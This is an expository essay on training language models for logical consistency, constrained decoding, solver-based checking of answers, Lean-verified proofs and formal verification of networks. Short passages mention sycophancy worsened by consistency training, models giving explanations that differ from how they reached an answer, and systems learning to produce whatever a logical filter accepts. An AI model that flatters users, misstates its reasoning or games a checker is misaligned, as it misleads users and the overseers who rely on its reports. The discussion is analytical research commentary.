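Training on implication alone made the model almost perfect on implication but almost always wrong on negation. It gave the same answer to a statement and its denial in about 99% of cases, so if it accepted "an albatross is a bird", it would nearly always accept "an albatross is not a bird" too. Nothing in its training had required it to take "not" into account. Training on both rules fixed this, but the factual score fell from 0.98 to 0.75. The same training raised the negation score of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.42 to 0.80.

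These scores are averages over four pairs of answer words, and the results depended heavily on which pair was used. The model trained only on negation scored 0.92 when answering "true" or "false" and 1.00 with "yes" or "no", but 0.01 with "correct" or "incorrect" and 0.00 with "right" or "wrong". Calanzone and colleagues trained with two of the pairs, apparently the first two. The model trained on both rules scored at least 0.76 with every pair.

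### How far the training carries over

The clearest success was with Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. Calanzone and colleagues trained it on the rules and the facts that appear as A, but withheld the facts that appear only as B. Its factual score on B-only facts about new subjects rose from 0.90 to 0.98. Ordinary training on the same facts without the rules reduced this score to 0.01, because about nine tenths of the facts were false and the model learned to reject nearly everything. The rules are most useful when facts are scarce, since ordinary training did as well as training with the rules when it used three quarters of all the facts.

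The trained model also satisfied more of the implications than a system that uses a solver to correct Macaw's answers afterwards (99% against 91%), and took about a third less time to answer. But the new subjects resembled the old ones (cockerels and albatrosses are both birds, for example), and Calanzone and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the gain.

They also tested the Llama-2-7B models on EntailmentBank, a set of multi-step scientific arguments, such as one about why melting ice keeps its mass. The model trained on implication satisfied at least 96% of the steps. However, in the yes-or-no version it answered "yes" to 2,557 of 2,635 statements and "no" to none, and the rest of its answers were unusable. Every statement in this test is labelled true, so a program that always printed "yes" would get a perfect score. The model trained on both rules sometimes answered "no". It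 satisfied 69% of the steps in the deepest arguments, compared with 63% for the untrained model, but in the shallowest arguments it satisfied 69%, compared with the untrained model's 87%. The training evidently carries over to similar facts, but these results are little evidence that the model learned to handle implication in general.

### Training on other kinds of consistency

Ordinary training scores each answer by itself, so it can't directly penalize a conflict between two answers. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a term to the training objective that scores related answers together. For a logical rule, the score can be 0 if the answers satisfy the rule and −1 if they don't, and the developer chooses the term's weight. The ordinary objective has to stay, because otherwise a model could be perfectly stable under rewording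 by giving every question the same answer.

Pres and colleagues target sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, among other problems. The consistency term would require the same answer whether or not the user has expressed an opinion. Yet they cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for studying it. This could happen if the model makes its two answers agree by moving the one it gives when no opinion is expressed towards the user's opinion.

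The same ambiguity affects training that compares what a model does with what it says it will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its stated rules correctly predict its behaviour. If the model says it refuses a type of request but then complies, training can remove the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule. Both changes earn the reward, but if the request is about making explosives, only making the model refuse is acceptable.

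Developers can also repair inconsistent training data. A model might rate one essay above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a method called REPAIR combines such comparisons into a ranking and trains the model on comparisons that match the ranking.

Better consistency with the rules doesn't always improve accuracy much. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports tests of the semantic loss on 18 prediction tasks, using rules written by language models. Even when those rules were equivalent to the correct ones, the average factual score (F1 again) rose by at most 0.02. The gain was larger on sudoku, at 0.11 to 0.15, where an unconstrained network satisfied the rules only 11% of the time. On several simpler tasks, the network already satisfied them more than 98% of the time, so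 there were few violations for the semantic loss to correct.

### Writing only permitted steps

In constrained decoding, the program that draws a model's tokens first rules out every token that would break a given rule, and then draws from the rest. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, used this to build the Logic Guide, which works as follows:

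1. The model restates each premise in English and adds a logical formula in double brackets. The guide ensures that the formula is well formed.
2. The model writes down the statement to prove or refute.
3. When the model opens a bracket for an inference, a theorem prover called Peano lists the conclusions that follow in one step. The model can write only something on this list, and its own probabilities determine which.
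4. The model puts the conclusion into English and continues.

If the premises are that whales are mammals and that mammals breathe air, the list includes "whales breathe air" but not "whales have gills", no matter how high a probability the model assigns to that continuation. Text outside the brackets is unconstrained.

Poesia and colleagues tested the guide on logic puzzles, some of which had false premises, such as "every composite number is prime", so general knowledge would not help. With the guide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from chance to about 80% on the harder of two sets and became nearly perfect on the other. LLaMA 13B, a smaller model, gained 10 to 20 percentage points on puzzles with false or made-up premises but did worse on the harder set. It tended to write "the dog sees the cat" as a relation between two animals in one place and as a property of the dog in another, so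 the prover could not connect the two. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones need less help with such puzzles. GPT-4 already scored 89% without the guide on puzzles with false premises.

Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, usually because they had left out a "not" when translating a sentence. More often they got stuck. They also made valid inferences that didn't help them reach an answer, because the prover lists the permitted steps but doesn't indicate which ones are useful. The Logic Theorist's designers faced the same difficulty in 1956. When no inferences were left, guided models declined to answer 78% of the time. Without the guide, most models guessed and presented the guess as a conclusion.

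The guide can also supply training data. Developers often train a model on its own solutions, keeping those that reach the right answer, but on a true-or-false puzzle, bad reasoning gets the right answer half the time. LLaMA 13B did not improve when Poesia and colleagues trained it this way without the guide. When they kept only solutions in which the guide had certified the answer, the model's accuracy rose from 72% to as much as 86%. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions and tested it, without the guide, on questions from law and business school admission tests. It scored 65% after training on guided solutions, 58.3% after training on unguided ones and 52.5% with no extra training.

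### Making two verdicts agree

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that applies a rule to complete answers instead of tokens. The method prompts a model to judge whether some premises make a statement true, make it false or leave it unknown, and then to judge the statement's denial in the same way. If one verdict is "true" and the other "false", the method accepts them. If either is "unknown", it prompts the model to reconsider. If only one is still "unknown", the method infers it from the other, so "false" for the denial becomes "true" for the statement. If both are still "unknown", it prompts the model with two yes-or-no questions about what the premises imply. If the model has judged the statement and its denial both true or both false, a further question decides between them.

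They used 204 problems from FOLIO, written as formulas.

| | GPT-5.2, asked once | GPT-5.2, with the method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked once | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
| Settled problems called "unknown" | 41.5% | 36.3% | 72.6% | 53.3% |
| Open problems given a definite answer | 8 of 69 | 8 of 69 | 13 of 69 | 21 of 69 |
| Average number of questions | 1 | 4.4 | 1 | 4.9 |

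The method reduced unnecessary "unknown" answers, but it also led Claude to give definite answers to more questions that the premises leave open. Huang and colleagues didn't let the models write out their reasoning, which probably explains some of the low starting scores. They also didn't compare the method with asking the same question four or five times. Part of the gain may come from telling the model to reconsider "unknown", which doesn't involve negation.

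The method guarantees agreement between the two verdicts only within one run. If a user asks about the denial in another session, it starts again with differently worded questions and might reach a conflicting answer. Formulas also made negation easy, because a program could put "NOT" in front of each one. Negating English sentences is harder, as Gu and Chen found with nested negation.

### What the rules cost

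Someone has to choose the rules, and a plausible rule can be wrong. Pres and colleagues suggest that when two statements contradict each other, the model should give opposite verdicts on them. Their example pairs "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan", which the model is meant to learn as a fact, with "the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period". These can't both be true, but both are in fact false. As written, the rule would penalize a model for rejecting both, when it should penalize only accepting both. Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules could damage a model's consistency and fluency, and that someone could deliberately use such rules to steer its conclusions.

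The calculation can also become very large, because the number of combinations of truth values doubles with each statement added to a rule. Calanzone and colleagues compile each rule into a logical circuit, after which the calculation time is proportional to the circuit's size. This took 2.5 milliseconds per rule, including the loss, but their combined rule involves only four statements, or 16 combinations. Compiling a large rulebook as a single formula could produce an enormous circuit. Training on one rule at a time avoids this, but a model that satisfies each of 100 independent rules with probability 0.99 satisfies all of them with probability of only about 0.37.

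Rules about whole texts are harder still to build in, because each token depends on the ones before it. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) describes an approximation that estimates how likely the rule is to hold for texts close to one the model has written. The method reduced toxic output from GPT-2, an early language model.

A hard constraint like the Logic Guide's avoids these estimates, but it guarantees only the form of the reasoning, so the premises have to come from a source more reliable than the model's own probabilities.

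### Does training for logic weaken ordinary understanding?

Someone who hears "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you ten pounds" will normally infer that they won't be paid if they don't mow it. This doesn't follow logically, but a model that failed to make the inference would misunderstand the offer. In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue against training models to conform to formal logic, because this risks suppressing their grasp of such inferences, which they could use to spot claims that are logically sound but misleading. They cite the work of Calanzone and colleagues as an example of such training.

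Chan and colleagues did no experiment to test this, and the other evidence is indirect. After training on both rules, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 52.3 to 62.2, meaning it got worse at predicting ordinary text, although Calanzone and colleagues write that their method does not harm fluency. But training on facts without any rules raised it to 116.9, so the cause may be narrow training on one-word answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report a perplexity of 78.22 both before and after training, which would be surprising if they had measured it again. The collapse on negation shows that training on one logical relation can damage another, but not that it damages everyday understanding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, improved on admission tests that require careful reading, though those tests also reward strict logic.

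The objection also applies better to some methods than to others. The semantic loss for "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" penalizes only the case where you mow and I don't pay. A model that also predicts no payment for an unmown lawn, as in the ordinary reading, satisfies the rule just as well, so the loss does not directly discourage that reading. Training examples that mark the reading as a mistake would discourage it directly, and the Logic Guide would prevent a model from writing it as an inference. Even then, a model might learn to distinguish between what follows from the offer and what the speaker probably meant. Researchers could test this by asking about both for a few hundred such sentences before and after training.

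## When a formal check accepts an answer, what has been shown?

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing a forbidden step. Developers can instead let the model write freely and have a separate program accept or reject the result. Such programs check three kinds of thing, and acceptance proves something different for each, although people call all the accepted results "verified".

| What the program checks | What acceptance proves | What else has to be right |
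|---|---|---|
| An ordinary-language answer, translated into formulas | The formulas follow from the written rules, or at least fit with them | The translation of the answer and the rules, and the facts of the case |
| A mathematical proof written in Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement and its definitions |
| A trained network, written as constraints | Every input in a stated range gives an output with a stated property | The property, the range, and the match between the constraints and the network in use |

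### Testing an explanation against the law

In Logic-LM and LINC, two systems from 2023, a language model translates a reasoning problem into formulas, and a solver or theorem prover works out what follows. Companies now sell checks that work in a similar way. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answers against rules extracted from a customer's policy documents. Amazon claims an accuracy of up to 99%, but that is a maximum, so customers can't infer from it how accurate the checks will be with their own documents.

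Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, describe a check of this kind in more detail. It concerns CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. When a county ends someone's benefits, it has to send a notice explaining why. The check has four steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each regulation into a formula, which the program stores with a citation.
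2. The same model translates the explanation in the notice.
3. The program adds the facts of the case, such as income and household size.
4. A solver tests whether all of this can be true together. If it can't, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which identifies the regulations involved.

In one case, San Diego County ended a one-person household's benefits because its gross income, $2,678.41, was above the $2,082 limit. The regulation makes a household ineligible if its gross income is above the limit, and the solver reported that the county's notice was consistent with the law. When the researchers changed only the decision, to "eligible", the solver reported a conflict and identified the right regulation.

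An answer can be consistent with a rule without following from it. Suppose the household's income had been $1,500, which is below the limit, so the county did not have that reason to end the benefits. The formulas that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla give for this case would still be consistent, because the rule implies nothing about households below the limit. The solver would catch the mistake only if the program also included a separate formula for the notice's claim that the income was above the limit.

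To show that a decision follows from the rule and the facts, the solver has to check whether they contradict the opposite decision. At $2,678.41, they contradict "eligible", so ineligibility follows. At $1,500 they don't, so the notice doesn't justify the decision. The researchers' reversed case is this test, but they use it as an example of a bad explanation, not to check the original one.

The solver gave the expected verdict about 98% of the time on 50 cases from appeal records, each tested in its original form and with the decision reversed. But a reversed decision is a blatant contradiction, so this is little evidence of how well the solver catches subtler mistakes, such as applying the limit for the wrong household size. Identifying the right regulations was harder, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The researchers also point out that an inconsistent explanation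 doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The household might be ineligible for a reason the notice doesn't mention.

Many statements are hard to put into formulas. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system for writing reports on damaged medical devices. It checks dates and identifiers by exact comparison, treating "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date and any other date as an error. For free text, it uses a neural network to score how similar each statement is to the source material. The system detected over 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented claims in free text. The similarity score is statistical, so passing this check does not prove that a statement follows from the source material.

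### Mistakes in translation

A solver's reasoning can be correct even when the formula it starts from is wrong. Language models make errors when they translate text into formulas, such as dropping a "not", reversing an "if", confusing "every" with "some", or adding a condition the text doesn't contain. Salla and colleagues found errors in 5% to 9% of the commitments they extracted, and harder sentences produce many more.

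In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) had three small open models translate English sentences into first-order logic. On three standard benchmarks, between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference formula. On a new benchmark of longer sentences, only 23% did, and 43% were not well formed. Frontier models would presumably do better, but the experiment didn't include any.

One way to check a translation is to ask a model whether it is correct. On the longer sentences, the best of the three models accepted 98.8% of correct translations, but also half of those in which Clark and Katz had planted a single mistake. Another method has a model turn the formula back into English and then into logic again, and compares the two formulas. This rejected nearly all of the faulty translations but accepted only 0.9% of the correct ones.

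Clark and Katz's program, FOL-Proof, reaches its verdict without a language model. It parses the sentence with a hand-written grammar of English and converts each possible reading into a formula. A solver then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of these by testing whether the two could ever differ in truth value. The program accepts the model's formula if it matches any reading, rejects it if a complete search finds no match, and otherwise abstains.

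It needs several readings because English is often ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a book, possibly a different one. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in collections used for this kind of research had more than one legitimate reading. Such ambiguities can affect whether people comply with a policy. Suppose Ada and Ben arrive with different sponsors under the office rule "a sponsor must accompany every contractor". They comply if each contractor can have a different sponsor, but not if the same sponsor must accompany them all.

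When Clark and Katz passed only certified translations to a reasoning program, every answer it gave was correct, but it answered far fewer questions. On the ProofWriter benchmark, the program answered about 90% of the questions when given the first translation that would run, and 85% of those answers were correct. It answered 25.5% when given only certified translations. On RuleTaker, the share answered fell from about 96% to 70%. A single uncertified premise blocks the whole problem, so the share answered would fall most for long documents.

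These benchmarks use simple, controlled English, and Clark and Katz prepared a separate set of conversion rules for each. A real contract would contain many constructions that the program can't interpret. Acceptance shows only that a formula matches some grammatical reading of a sentence, which may not be the one the writer meant. In a few cases FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". An office that writes "some visitors are not contractors" could end up with the formula for "no visitor is a contractor".

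### The same words in another logic

A formal check can accept or reject even a faithful translation depending on which logic it uses. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, give the example of a student who has a duty to hand in an assignment. Most people would infer that she is allowed to hand it in, but in ordinary first-order logic this doesn't follow unless someone adds a premise linking obligation to permission. The logic KD includes that link as an axiom.

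The same axiom makes conflicting duties contradictory. Suppose a hospital's rules imply that a doctor ought to keep a patient's secret and also that she ought not to. In KD, the first duty implies that she is permitted to keep it, and so has no duty not to, which contradicts the second. The duties are consistent if we write them as ordinary first-order statements without the linking premise. KD is the better choice for a hospital that wants to discover such conflicts, but a hospital that already knows about them and wants its system to keep working until they are resolved needs a logic that tolerates them.

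Farjami and colleagues compared four logics on 103 problems, many of them about medical ethics. A language model explained why a conclusion follows, a theorem prover checked the explanation, and the model could revise it up to three times. GPT-4o with the logic KD had the highest acceptance rate, at 77.67%. First-order logic had a lower rate overall but the highest on common-sense problems. A prover will tend to accept more explanations under a logic with more axioms, so KD's higher rate doesn't show that its axioms are the right ones for medical ethics.

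The choice of solver can also affect the result. Two correct solvers can't give opposite answers to the same question in the same logic, but one may run out of time where the other finishes. Clark and Katz initially allowed three seconds for each comparison and counted a timeout as no verdict. Prolog-style programs also treat whatever they can't prove as false, whereas a classical prover leaves it open. Suppose a policy lets anyone who is not a contractor enter without a sponsor, and no record shows whether Ben is a contractor. The Prolog-style program would let him in without a sponsor, while the classical prover would report that the policy and the record don't settle whether he may enter without one.

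### True claims that mislead

Chan and colleagues argue that a conclusion may be unfit to publish even when the translation is right, the logic is appropriate and the premises are true. In their example, the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%, and a fact-checking system has to assess the claim "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." The claim follows from the fact about France, but readers will infer that other countries may face an increase, which nothing in the source supports.

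Other valid steps have similar effects. "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%" follows from the fact that they will, but it suggests that they might not. Joining the original statement to itself with "and" suggests two increases in a row.

Chan and colleagues propose asking a language model to list what readers would infer from a claim. A logical checker would then test each inference against the source, and the claim's score would be the share that pass. They haven't tested this, and the score would depend heavily on the length of the list. A claim with one supported and one unsupported inference would score 0.5, but the same claim would score 0.9 if the model listed eight more supported inferences.

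One objection is that people who want to mislead will tell simple lies rather than construct misleading statements with "or". One reply is that automated systems could learn to produce whatever a logical filter lets through, which is plausible for any filter that stays in use. Another objection is that a system could show users the derivation and let them judge. But many users won't read it, and those who ask a model to interpret it are relying on the model again.

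The remaining objection is that a checker could require a claim both to follow from the source and to pass a second test. Chan and colleagues reply that this would reject reasonable inferences that are not logically valid, such as the step from "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates by 0.5%" to "it is possible that it will not". But a purely logical checker already rejects that inference, so this is not a reason to leave out the second test.

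A good second test would also use logic, to look for a stronger statement that the source supports. The source proves that tariffs for France will go up, so "or some other European countries" only weakens the claim, and the checker can flag it or suggest the stronger version. It can treat "it is possible that" in the same way.

A formal check of a sentence's literal meaning would miss some of what the sentence suggests. "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" suggests that he decided after the fight, but it is literally true even if he decided a week earlier. A person or a language model has to notice the suggested order. Once someone has written it down as a separate claim, a solver can check it against the dates.

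### Proofs that Lean accepts

Mathematical claims avoid many of these problems because mathematicians already define their terms precisely, but proofs of these claims can still be very hard to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that it is hard to establish without expert review whether such proofs are correct.

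In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to another ten problems, with formal proofs. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of the company's model Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that each problem had been open for at least ten years, that the manuscript was 249 pages long, and that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

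Lean applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a careful mathematician, a model that guesses, or someone trying to deceive. A human referee who reads 249 pages may let a step pass because the author is usually right. With Lean, readers need to trust only the axioms and the small core program that checks proofs. Authors can add axioms, so the absence of "sorry" is not enough, and a reviewer should also have Lean list the axioms that each proof uses.

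The formal statement still has to express what the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalizes it but mistakenly defines "prime" to mean "odd". This version is easy to prove because any even number n is the sum of n − 1 and 1, which are both odd. Lean would accept the proof. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on. That takes expertise, but usually much less time than reading the proof.

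Pawlowski (2026), in *Medvedev Logic Is Not Decidable. It Is Π₁⁰-Complete. Who Would Have Guessed?*, shows how a formal proof can cover part of a result. Medvedev logic, a system from 1962, lies between intuitionistic and classical logic, and whether an algorithm could determine which formulas belong to it was an open question. Pawlowski set out to prove that one could, but his work with several AI models suggested that none could. The central idea, translating a puzzle about tiles into formulas, came from the models.

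The proof has two parts. Pawlowski first shows that a set of tiles can cover a grid whose opposite edges join up if and only if a certain formula is not in the logic. He then uses a known theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether it can cover such a grid. With the help of AI, he formalized the paper in Lean up to its last section, which uses the known theorem. He stopped there because he couldn't reconstruct the necessary facts about a type of computing machine that differs slightly from the default one in Lean's mathematical library.

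Lean has therefore checked the new and difficult part, but not the main theorem. Pawlowski regards the missing facts as standard, and a mathematician can check the last step in the usual way. He also says his knowledge of Lean is basic, so it would be worth having an expert confirm that the formal definitions match those in the paper.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. Readers should treat the two groups differently even though the same model wrote both. If 100 unformalized proofs each had a 98% chance of being correct, and their errors were independent, the chance that all of them were correct would be only about 13%. For the formalized results, the main remaining risk is that the statement proved in Lean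 doesn't match the claim in the manuscript.

### Theorems about a network

The checks described so far apply to something a model has written. One can also prove a theorem about the model itself, which covers outputs the model has not yet produced.

Many networks are built from units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose a tiny network assesses loan applications from an applicant's income x and debt d, both between 0 and 10 and measured in tens of thousands of dollars. It has two such units and a score:

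- a = max(0, x − d)
- b = max(0, x − 8)
- score = a − 4b

The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 2. We want to know whether a higher income could ever turn an approval into a refusal. Darwiche gives this as an example of a property people might want to prove about a lending system.

Each unit becomes a choice between two constraints. For the first unit, either x ≥ d and a = x − d, or x < d and a = 0. We write these constraints for two applicants with the same debt, then add that the second has the higher income and that the lender approves the first and refuses the second. An SMT solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. It could return a debt of 1 and incomes of 8 and 10. The first applicant scores 7, and the second scores 9 − 8 = 1, so the network has a fault. If the solver returned "unsatisfiable" instead, that would prove that no such pair exists among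 the infinitely many in the range, which testing could not show.

Two applicants and two units give four two-way choices, or 16 combinations, and the constraints within each combination are linear. A network with n units gives up to 2ⁿ combinations. Reluplex, a solver published in 2017 by Guy Katz (also one of FOL-Proof's designers) and colleagues, handles such networks without splitting them into every combination. This helps a great deal, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially. Computers also round numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic might not hold for the network as it runs.

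The logical circuits that Darwiche describes, which showed that three pixels were enough to identify one handwritten 0, can also explain decisions about people. In one of his examples, a classifier uses a blood test, a urine test and a scan to decide whether a patient is pregnant. Susan tests positive on all three. The circuit shows that either her positive scan or her positive blood and urine tests together would be enough for the classifier to decide she is pregnant, whatever the remaining results were. Darwiche calls each such minimal set of facts a sufficient reason.

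Sufficient reasons can also reveal bias. Darwiche describes a university admissions classifier that considers whether an applicant comes from a rich town. He counts a decision as biased if changing only that fact would reverse it. Robin's admission has five sufficient reasons, two of which don't include her town, so it is not biased. Scott's has four, and all of them include his town, so he would have been refused if he had not come from a rich town.

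The check proves that the classifier is unbiased only under the check's definition of bias. If that definition requires only that decisions not depend on the applicant's town, a classifier that used the school's name instead could pass and still make much the same decisions.

Circuits can also be used to measure how easily a decision changes. Researchers trained two networks of the same design to tell handwritten 1s from 2s in images of 256 black or white pixels. The networks had similar accuracy (98.18% and 96.93%), but reversing a decision took an average of 11.77 pixel changes for the first and only 3.62 for the second. These averages cover all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, which are too many to test individually. Nearly all of those images look like random noise, however, so the averages may not reflect how the networks treat actual handwriting.

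These networks are tiny compared with a language model, which has billions of parameters. Faster solvers and compilers will make it possible to check larger networks, but people will still have to specify the property to prove. "A higher income never causes a refusal" is easy to write as a formula, whereas nobody knows how to write "this answer will not mislead the reader" as a condition on a list of tokens.

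### Proposals for proved safety

Some researchers nevertheless want proofs to be the basis of AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. Such a guarantee would cover situations that nobody had tested. Even an untrusted AI could supply the proof because, as with Lean, the author's reliability wouldn't matter.

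Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about it. The proposals allow a world model to include probabilities, so a proof can show that harm is unlikely rather than impossible. But if those probabilities are wrong, the system may be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

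How serious this is depends on the property being proved. Suppose a network controls an insulin pump. A proof that it never orders more than a fixed dose per hour concerns only the network's output and needs no model of the patient. Engineers may not even need to analyse the network, because they can put a short program between it and the pump to cap the dose, and prove that the program works. A proof that the pump never harms anyone would need an accurate model of how patients eat, exercise and fall ill. Proofs of limits like the first are realistic and worth having. Most of the harms people worry about from a general assistant with millions of users are of the second type, and Dickson's objection is hard to answer for those.

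### The argument and the decision

A network can write a valid argument for an answer it reached some other way, so checking its text can give a different result from proving something about the network itself. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla designed their check to work whether a rule-based program, a learned model or a caseworker made the decision. This makes the check widely usable, but it also allows a notice to pass when the real reason for the decision differs from the one stated.

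Galitsky and Ilvovsky (2026), in *A Discourse-based Tool Series for Logical Validation of LLMs*, turn a model's written reasoning into a logic program, run it, and compare the result with the model's conclusion. They treat a mismatch as a possible sign of inconsistency in the model's internal logic. A mismatch shows that something is wrong with the text or its translation, but the model might have reached its conclusion by some other route and then explained it badly. Even when the results match, the written reasoning might be a good explanation that the model didn't use to reach its conclusion.

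Suppose the university that admitted Scott has a rule of admitting everyone who passes the entrance exam, and a language model writes to tell him that he was admitted because he passed. If he did pass, the letter's argument is valid and its premises are true, and a solver would accept it, even though the classifier would have refused him if he had come from a poorer town.

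## Do learned systems that reason well show that intelligence needs no logical foundation?

Language models learned to reason from examples, without anyone giving them axioms or a theorem prover, and the best of them now solve research-level problems in mathematics. It is tempting to conclude that intelligence never needed logic. But a "logical foundation" could mean at least four things:

- Logic is the mechanism of intelligence, which is the logicist claim.
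- Deduction is a skill that an intelligent system acquires, as people learn long division.
- Logic is the standard by which reasoning counts as correct, whoever or whatever produced it.
- Logic is a tool that intelligent systems use, for example when they run a solver.

Israel (1993) pointed out in *The Role(s) of Logic in Artificial Intelligence* that logic plays several roles in AI. Evidence that it does not play one of them can leave the case for the others unchanged, or even strengthen it.

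### People and dogs

Hornischer and Icard (2025) write in a blog post that logic and AI began to drift apart in the 1990s, when researchers realized that fairly shallow statistical techniques were enough for many applications. The logician Yuri Gurevich traces the problem further back. In a position paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), he wrote that the founders of AI had overestimated the role of deduction in intelligence, and that modern logic is "mathematical, deductive, and thus limited". He added that even mathematics is more than deduction, because it is also the art of finding useful models of reality. In McCarthy's barometer example, the height of the building can be deduced from a formula, but choosing the formula takes more than deduction.

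Gurevich's main argument compares people with dogs. He admits that nobody has a good measure of either's intelligence, but thinks there is a convincing case that the gap between human and dog intelligence is much smaller than dog intelligence itself. Dogs find their way home, catch prey and read people's moods, all without proving theorems. If deduction falls entirely within the gap, it can't be a large part of human intelligence. If the gap were a tenth of dog intelligence, for example, deduction would make up at most one eleventh of human intelligence, or about 9%.

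Gurevich relies here on an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) quotes. By the 1980s programs could play checkers as well as an adult, but nobody could give a machine the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and explained the gap by the fact that perception and movement had evolved over about a billion years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000.

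This argument is persuasive against the view that intelligence is mostly deduction, but the subtraction treats intelligence as a sum of separate parts and measures each part's importance by its size. A dog and an engineer can both see a bridge, but only the engineer can work out whether it will hold a lorry. Even if that ability is a small addition to what the dog has, it can matter a great deal. The comparison is also of little use for understanding language models, which are good at much of what dogs can't do but have no experience of physical activities such as chasing. Gurevich and Blass themselves expect machine intelligence to be incomparable to ours, as airplanes are to birds.

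We don't know whether dogs deduce. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a dog that follows a scent to a place where three roads meet, sniffs at the first two, and runs down the third without sniffing. Its choice matches the conclusion of a valid argument: the prey took one of the three roads, it didn't take the first or the second, so it took the third. The dog might have reasoned this way, or it might just have a habit of trying whatever is left, and we can't tell which by watching it choose correctly.

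### What the mathematics scores show

The same problem arises with language models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The best model scored about 5% at the set's release in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

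The two scores come from different versions of the set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, down from 50. But if the original Tier 4 had errors at that rate, a perfect mathematician could still have scored about 58% on it, so a score of 5% was mostly real failure.

Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer. To get 97.6% of such problems right, a model that never noticed its own mistakes could make a mistake in no more than about one step in 4,000. Astra probably makes more mistakes than that and catches many of them. Either way, it's hard to see how it could do so well without being good at telling what follows from what. However, the test checks only final answers, and a solver can sometimes work out a few small cases and guess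 the pattern. The machine-checked proofs of new results are better evidence because every step in them has to be valid.

All this is strong evidence against the claim that a machine must be built on deduction to reason well. McDermott gave reasons to doubt that claim in 1987, but he had no rival system to cite. Now there is one, and its ability comes from training rather than from hand-written axioms.

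The scores are much weaker evidence of what happens inside the network, where training may have produced a procedure that follows rules of inference. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, ask whether language models keep track of assumptions, intermediate results and subgoals, as a person doing a proof must, or only emulate this with surface patterns. If researchers found such a record inside a network, a weaker version of the mechanism claim would still hold, namely that good deduction requires something that works like rules, even though nobody has to write them down.

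### Stopping to think

Gurevich and Blass draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast thinking, which is automatic and effortless, and slow thinking, which is deliberate. If you ask a friend on a walk to multiply 23 by 78 in his head, which takes slow thinking, he will almost certainly stop walking. Gurevich and Blass regard the laws of thought that George Boole found in the nineteenth century as laws of slow thinking, and doubt that fast thinking has a comparable algebra. It does have rules of thumb, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Fast thinking also aims to produce a suitable response rather than to establish a truth. For example, a company's chatbot should quickly detect that a customer whose laptop arrived late and broken is upset, and respond accordingly.

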